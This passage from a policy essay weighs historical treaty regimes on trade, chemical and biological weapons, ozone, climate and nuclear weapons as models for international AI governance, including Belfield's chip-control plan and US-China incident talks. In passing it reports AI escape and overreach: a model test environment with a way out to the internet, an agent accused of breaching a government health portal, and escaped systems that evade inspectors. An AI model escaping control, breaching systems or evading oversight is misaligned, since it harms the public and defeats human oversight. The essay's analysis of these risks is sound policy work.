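On the other side, large negotiations are slow. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree a 26% cut in tariffs. The Uruguay Round, which began in 1986, took 91 months to bring 125 parties to a 38% cut, though it also covered services and intellectual property, so the number of parties doesn't explain all of the extra time. A 91-month AI negotiation ending in late 2026 would have started before OpenAI released the full version of GPT-2, an early language model. Central bodies can also fail, and if one body handles everything, its failure affects everything. Critics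 accused the World Health Organization of giving in to corporate influence during the 2009 flu pandemic, and the International Labour Organization struggled to reform itself in the 1990s.

Strict rules also deter countries from joining a treaty, while lenient rules achieve less. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris climate agreement kept its legal obligations light so that the American president could join without the Senate's approval, and the United States has since left it twice. Suppose the developers in countries that join a strict AI treaty account for 40% of total risk, and the treaty halves the risk from them. It cuts total risk by 20%, more than a lenient treaty that every country joins and that cuts risk by 15%. But if a quarter of the members' risky work moves to countries outside the strict treaty, that treaty also cuts total risk by only 15%.

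Cihon and colleagues think the last two considerations, forum shopping and policy coordination, could favour either side. Separate bodies allow forum shopping, in which governments take an issue to whichever body suits them. Rich countries moved intellectual property from a UN development body to a specialist agency and then to the WTO, over poorer countries' protests. But campaigners who despaired of one set of talks on landmines also went elsewhere, and won the Ottawa Treaty banning the weapons. A central body makes policy coordination easier, but separate ones can merge over time, as the 1947 tariff agreement and many other trade deals did over decades to become the WTO.

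They concluded that a well-designed central body for a coherent set of issues could help, but a bad one that governments can't easily replace would be "a fate worse than fragmentation". They expected fragmentation to continue and wanted someone to monitor whether the various bodies cooperate, fill gaps or contradict one another. They gave only one or two examples per argument, which can't show how often each problem occurs. For catastrophic risk, their most useful idea is a central body limited to linked high-risk uses of AI, or to the computing hardware behind them. This would resemble the layered design, but at the international level.

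### Chemical and biological weapons

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of both chemical and biological weapons in war. In 1968 Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons separately, because a full ban on chemical ones looked much further off. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993.

The chemical treaty, the later of the two, is much stronger. When Rhodes and Kemp compared them, it had an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, with about 500 staff and €70 million a year. The biological treaty had a support unit of three people and no means of verification, and talks to add verification had collapsed in 2001.

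The Soviet Union joined the biological treaty and then ran an enormous secret weapons programme in breach of it. By contrast, inspectors had verified the destruction of every declared chemical stockpile by 2023. But inspection doesn't guarantee compliance, since Syria used chemical weapons even after joining the chemical treaty.

Even 500 inspectors might not have made the biological treaty work, because biological weapons production is harder to detect than chemical weapons production. A military stockpile of nerve agent needs a large plant, but someone can grow bacteria from a tiny sample in equipment that vaccine makers also use. This difficulty helps explain why the biological treaty has no inspectorate, and it would also make an inspectorate less effective.

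Governments may have banned biological weapons 21 years sooner by not waiting for a joint treaty that also covered chemical weapons. But half a century later, they still haven't agreed how to check compliance with the ban. If governments sign a quick AI treaty and leave verification for later, they may never agree on verification either.

The chemical treaty also shows how AI laws could combine a broad definition of danger with lists of specific dangers. It bans any toxic chemical intended for a hostile purpose, including ones nobody has invented yet, and uses lists of particular chemicals to decide which plants need the closest inspection.

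### Ozone and climate

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 controls chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The parties can speed up cuts in a listed chemical in response to new science, by a two-thirds vote if they can't reach consensus, and the change binds all of them without fresh ratification. But adding a new chemical takes a formal amendment. The protocol also restricts trade in these chemicals with countries outside it, which gives those countries a reason to join. Every UN member has joined, and Rhodes and Kemp call the protocol's control of ozone-depleting substances effective.

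The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set targets and timetables, as Montreal had, but for greenhouse gases from most of the economy. Only richer countries had binding targets, the United States never ratified it, and it didn't enter into force until 2005. New targets needed an amendment that countries had to ratify, and the amendment for 2013 to 2020 took effect on the last day of 2020.

The Montreal Protocol is good evidence for adjustable rules but weaker evidence for narrow ones. Only a few companies made ozone-depleting chemicals, and substitutes were within reach, whereas almost everyone burns fossil fuels, so a protocol on carbon dioxide alone might have fared no better than Kyoto. Montreal's narrow scope also encouraged manufacturers to switch to hydrofluorocarbons, which spare the ozone layer but are potent greenhouse gases. The parties eventually dealt with these in the Kigali Amendment.

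The adjustment clause is the part of the Montreal Protocol most worth copying for AI. It lets the parties tighten their rules when the evidence changes, whereas under the FRONTIER Act officials could raise the computing threshold but not lower it.

### Can many institutions do better than one?

Climate policy now involves many bodies, including the UN climate convention, development banks, and the agencies for aviation and shipping. The political scientists Robert Keohane and David Victor called this a regime complex, a set of partly overlapping institutions for one problem with no single body above them. In their 2011 article *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*, they argued that such a complex could be better than any comprehensive regime governments were likely to accept.

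Keohane and Victor argue that governments differ in how much they care about climate change and how much they can do about it, and that none knows exactly what deep emissions cuts will cost. Governments therefore hesitate to make large promises to everyone at once, but may make smaller ones to a group with similar interests. A regime complex is flexible, since countries can agree on forests before they agree on aircraft, and adaptable, since members can change one institution without renegotiating the rest. But Keohane and Victor add that the parts must fit together, hold their members to account and treat countries fairly, among other things, and that a complex that fails these tests may have no advantage.

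Critics doubt that separate institutions will organise themselves so well. Fariborz Zelli and Harro van Asselt, whom Cihon and colleagues quote, write that supporters of decentralised governance trust in "the invisible hand of a market of institutions". The early results in climate policy were also modest. In 2019, Rhodes and Kemp found that the aviation scheme was voluntary and relied on offsets, and that the shipping strategy was non-binding and too weak to keep warming below 2°C. Defenders can reply that a single treaty would have achieved even less. Kyoto's history makes that plausible, though it can't be tested.

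The case for a regime complex for AI depends largely on whether partial cooperation helps, as it does with climate change, where each country that cuts its emissions reduces warming a little even if others do nothing. The case is reasonably good for DNA screening and network security, where each country that acts removes some opportunities for attackers. It is weaker for a severe loss of control, because if one careless developer's system escaped and spread worldwide, the care taken by all the other developers might not help much.

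### Nuclear weapons: separate instruments that depend on each other

Governments built the regime against the spread of nuclear weapons in pieces. In 1957 they founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes civilian nuclear power and inspects nuclear material. In the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept IAEA inspections. The treaty also forbids members to export nuclear material or specialised equipment to those countries unless the IAEA can inspect the material. After India's nuclear test in 1974, exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which agrees on lists of sensitive goods and the conditions for selling them.

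Each piece makes the others more useful. A country that wants foreign reactor fuel has a reason to accept inspectors, and the inspectors give the seller some assurance that the fuel stays in the reactor.

The arrangement has had serious failures. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal before testing a bomb. Before 1991 the IAEA mostly checked material that governments had declared, and it missed a secret Iraqi programme. Still, only nine countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than many people feared in the 1960s.

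This example is encouraging for supporters of separate instruments, but all the pieces address a single pathway, and their drafters designed them to fit together. AI bills from rival committees that never refer to one another would not have that advantage.

### Belfield's four institutions for AI

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, applies the nuclear model to frontier AI. The proposal has four parts:

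1. **National regulation.** Companies notify their government before very large training runs. Over time, regulators add risk assessments, stronger security, audits of data centres and approval before release.
2. **An International AI Agency.** It sets common standards, checks that members follow them and helps to spread AI's benefits. It might eventually inspect data centres.
3. **A Secure Chips Agreement.** Members refuse to export the most advanced AI chips to countries that don't meet the agency's standards.
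4. **A joint project.** The United States, its allies and private companies share the cost of training the most advanced systems, and eventually absorb competing projects.

The plan relies on control over access to chips, much as the nuclear regime relies on control over access to nuclear fuel and equipment. Each kind of sensitive equipment that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. Belfield thinks a registry could start with reports from just six companies.

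Inspectors could check a chip's location by sending it a coded challenge and timing the reply. If a chip diverted from Europe to China were 7,000 kilometres further away, the signal would have to travel an extra 14,000 kilometres there and back, which takes about 47 milliseconds even at the speed of light. That delay is far longer than the few microseconds Belfield suggests, so this form of smuggling should be easier to detect.

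Critics of an "IAEA for AI" object that governments don't agree on the danger and that software is intangible. Belfield replies that tests of new models will supply evidence about the danger, and that training needs enormous physical facilities. The second reply answers the objection for training but not for what happens afterwards. An inspectorate for training runs might have known which models OpenAI was building in July 2026 without knowing that the company's test environment had a way out to the internet.

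The plan also assumes that better models will keep needing more computing power. Belfield accepts that the plan would make much less sense if new methods reduced that need, or if developers could spread training over many small sites. Companies may also resist inspections. American drug companies lobbied against verification of the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s to protect their trade secrets, and AI developers have at least as much confidential information to protect.

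Belfield compares the joint project with a private and a purely national one and ranks it first on five of seven qualities, including safety and legitimacy, but last on feasibility. These rankings are personal judgements. The American basis for the first institution has also weakened, because President Trump rescinded the Biden order on which it partly relied.

The largest difficulty is China, which Belfield expects to stay outside the agency because of its rivalry with the United States, fears of espionage and objections to the existing export controls. The chip agreement would at least let China buy advanced chips if it met the standards. But if China stayed out, the regime would leave one of the two leading AI powers unsupervised and give it a strong reason to make its own chips.

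### The talks between the United States and China

Direct talks have been far more modest. Participants in a 2024 meeting in Switzerland told the Los Angeles Times, for *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), that Chinese officials dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to export controls. That November the two governments still agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Interest in an emergency channel revived in spring 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials in both countries.

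In September 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a separate channel for incidents. The official statements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are nearly identical, except that the American one uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". In November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the next talks were still due and that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

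The channel depends on domestic law. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, points out in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government must require major AI companies to report serious incidents before the two can agree on which ones to share. The United States has no general federal reporting requirement, and California's reports go to a state office, so federal officials may not learn of an escape that they would need to warn Beijing about.

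A channel between two countries also leaves out all other countries. Australia, for example, has no part in the arrangement, but VOA reports that it has accused an OpenAI agent of breaching a government health portal. Wider cooperation looks unlikely soon. Chatham House (2026), a British think tank, argues that competition makes it nearly impossible for now, and that governments should prepare plans to put forward after an AI crisis. The G20's Carolina Principles leave the work mainly to existing national regulators.

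### Where the comparisons break down

Nuclear inspectors can compare the uranium or plutonium that enters a plant with what leaves it, and investigate if some is missing. A similar check would not detect the copying of an AI model, because the thief leaves the original in place. Different parts of the AI problem therefore resemble the problems that different older regimes address.

| Part of the problem | Nearest older regime | What inspectors could check | Where the comparison fails |
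|---|---|---|---|
| Training a frontier model | Nuclear safeguards | Advanced chips and large data centres | Better methods may reduce the number of chips needed |
| Keeping a finished model secure | Biological weapons | Security at known sites | Copies can spread worldwide within hours |
| Making a pathogen with AI's help | Controls on chemical suppliers | DNA suppliers and benchtop machines | Orders are small and can look ordinary |
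| Stopping a system that has escaped | None | The developer's records and monitoring | Chemicals and uranium don't try to avoid inspectors |

The number of actors also grows along the chain. A treaty among a few governments could cover chips and training, but not everyone who already has a copy of an open-weight model.

An agreement is simpler with only two leading powers, since they have one relationship to manage, while the UN's 193 members have 18,528. But either power can wreck the agreement by leaving. Checking on each other from a distance would also be hard. Early American and Soviet arms agreements relied on satellite images, in which each side could count the other's missile silos. Satellite images can show a data centre, but not whether the machines inside are training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions. An AI agreement would probably need inspectors or trusted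 monitoring equipment inside the other side's buildings from the start, and Moscow didn't accept on-site inspections of its nuclear missiles until 1987.
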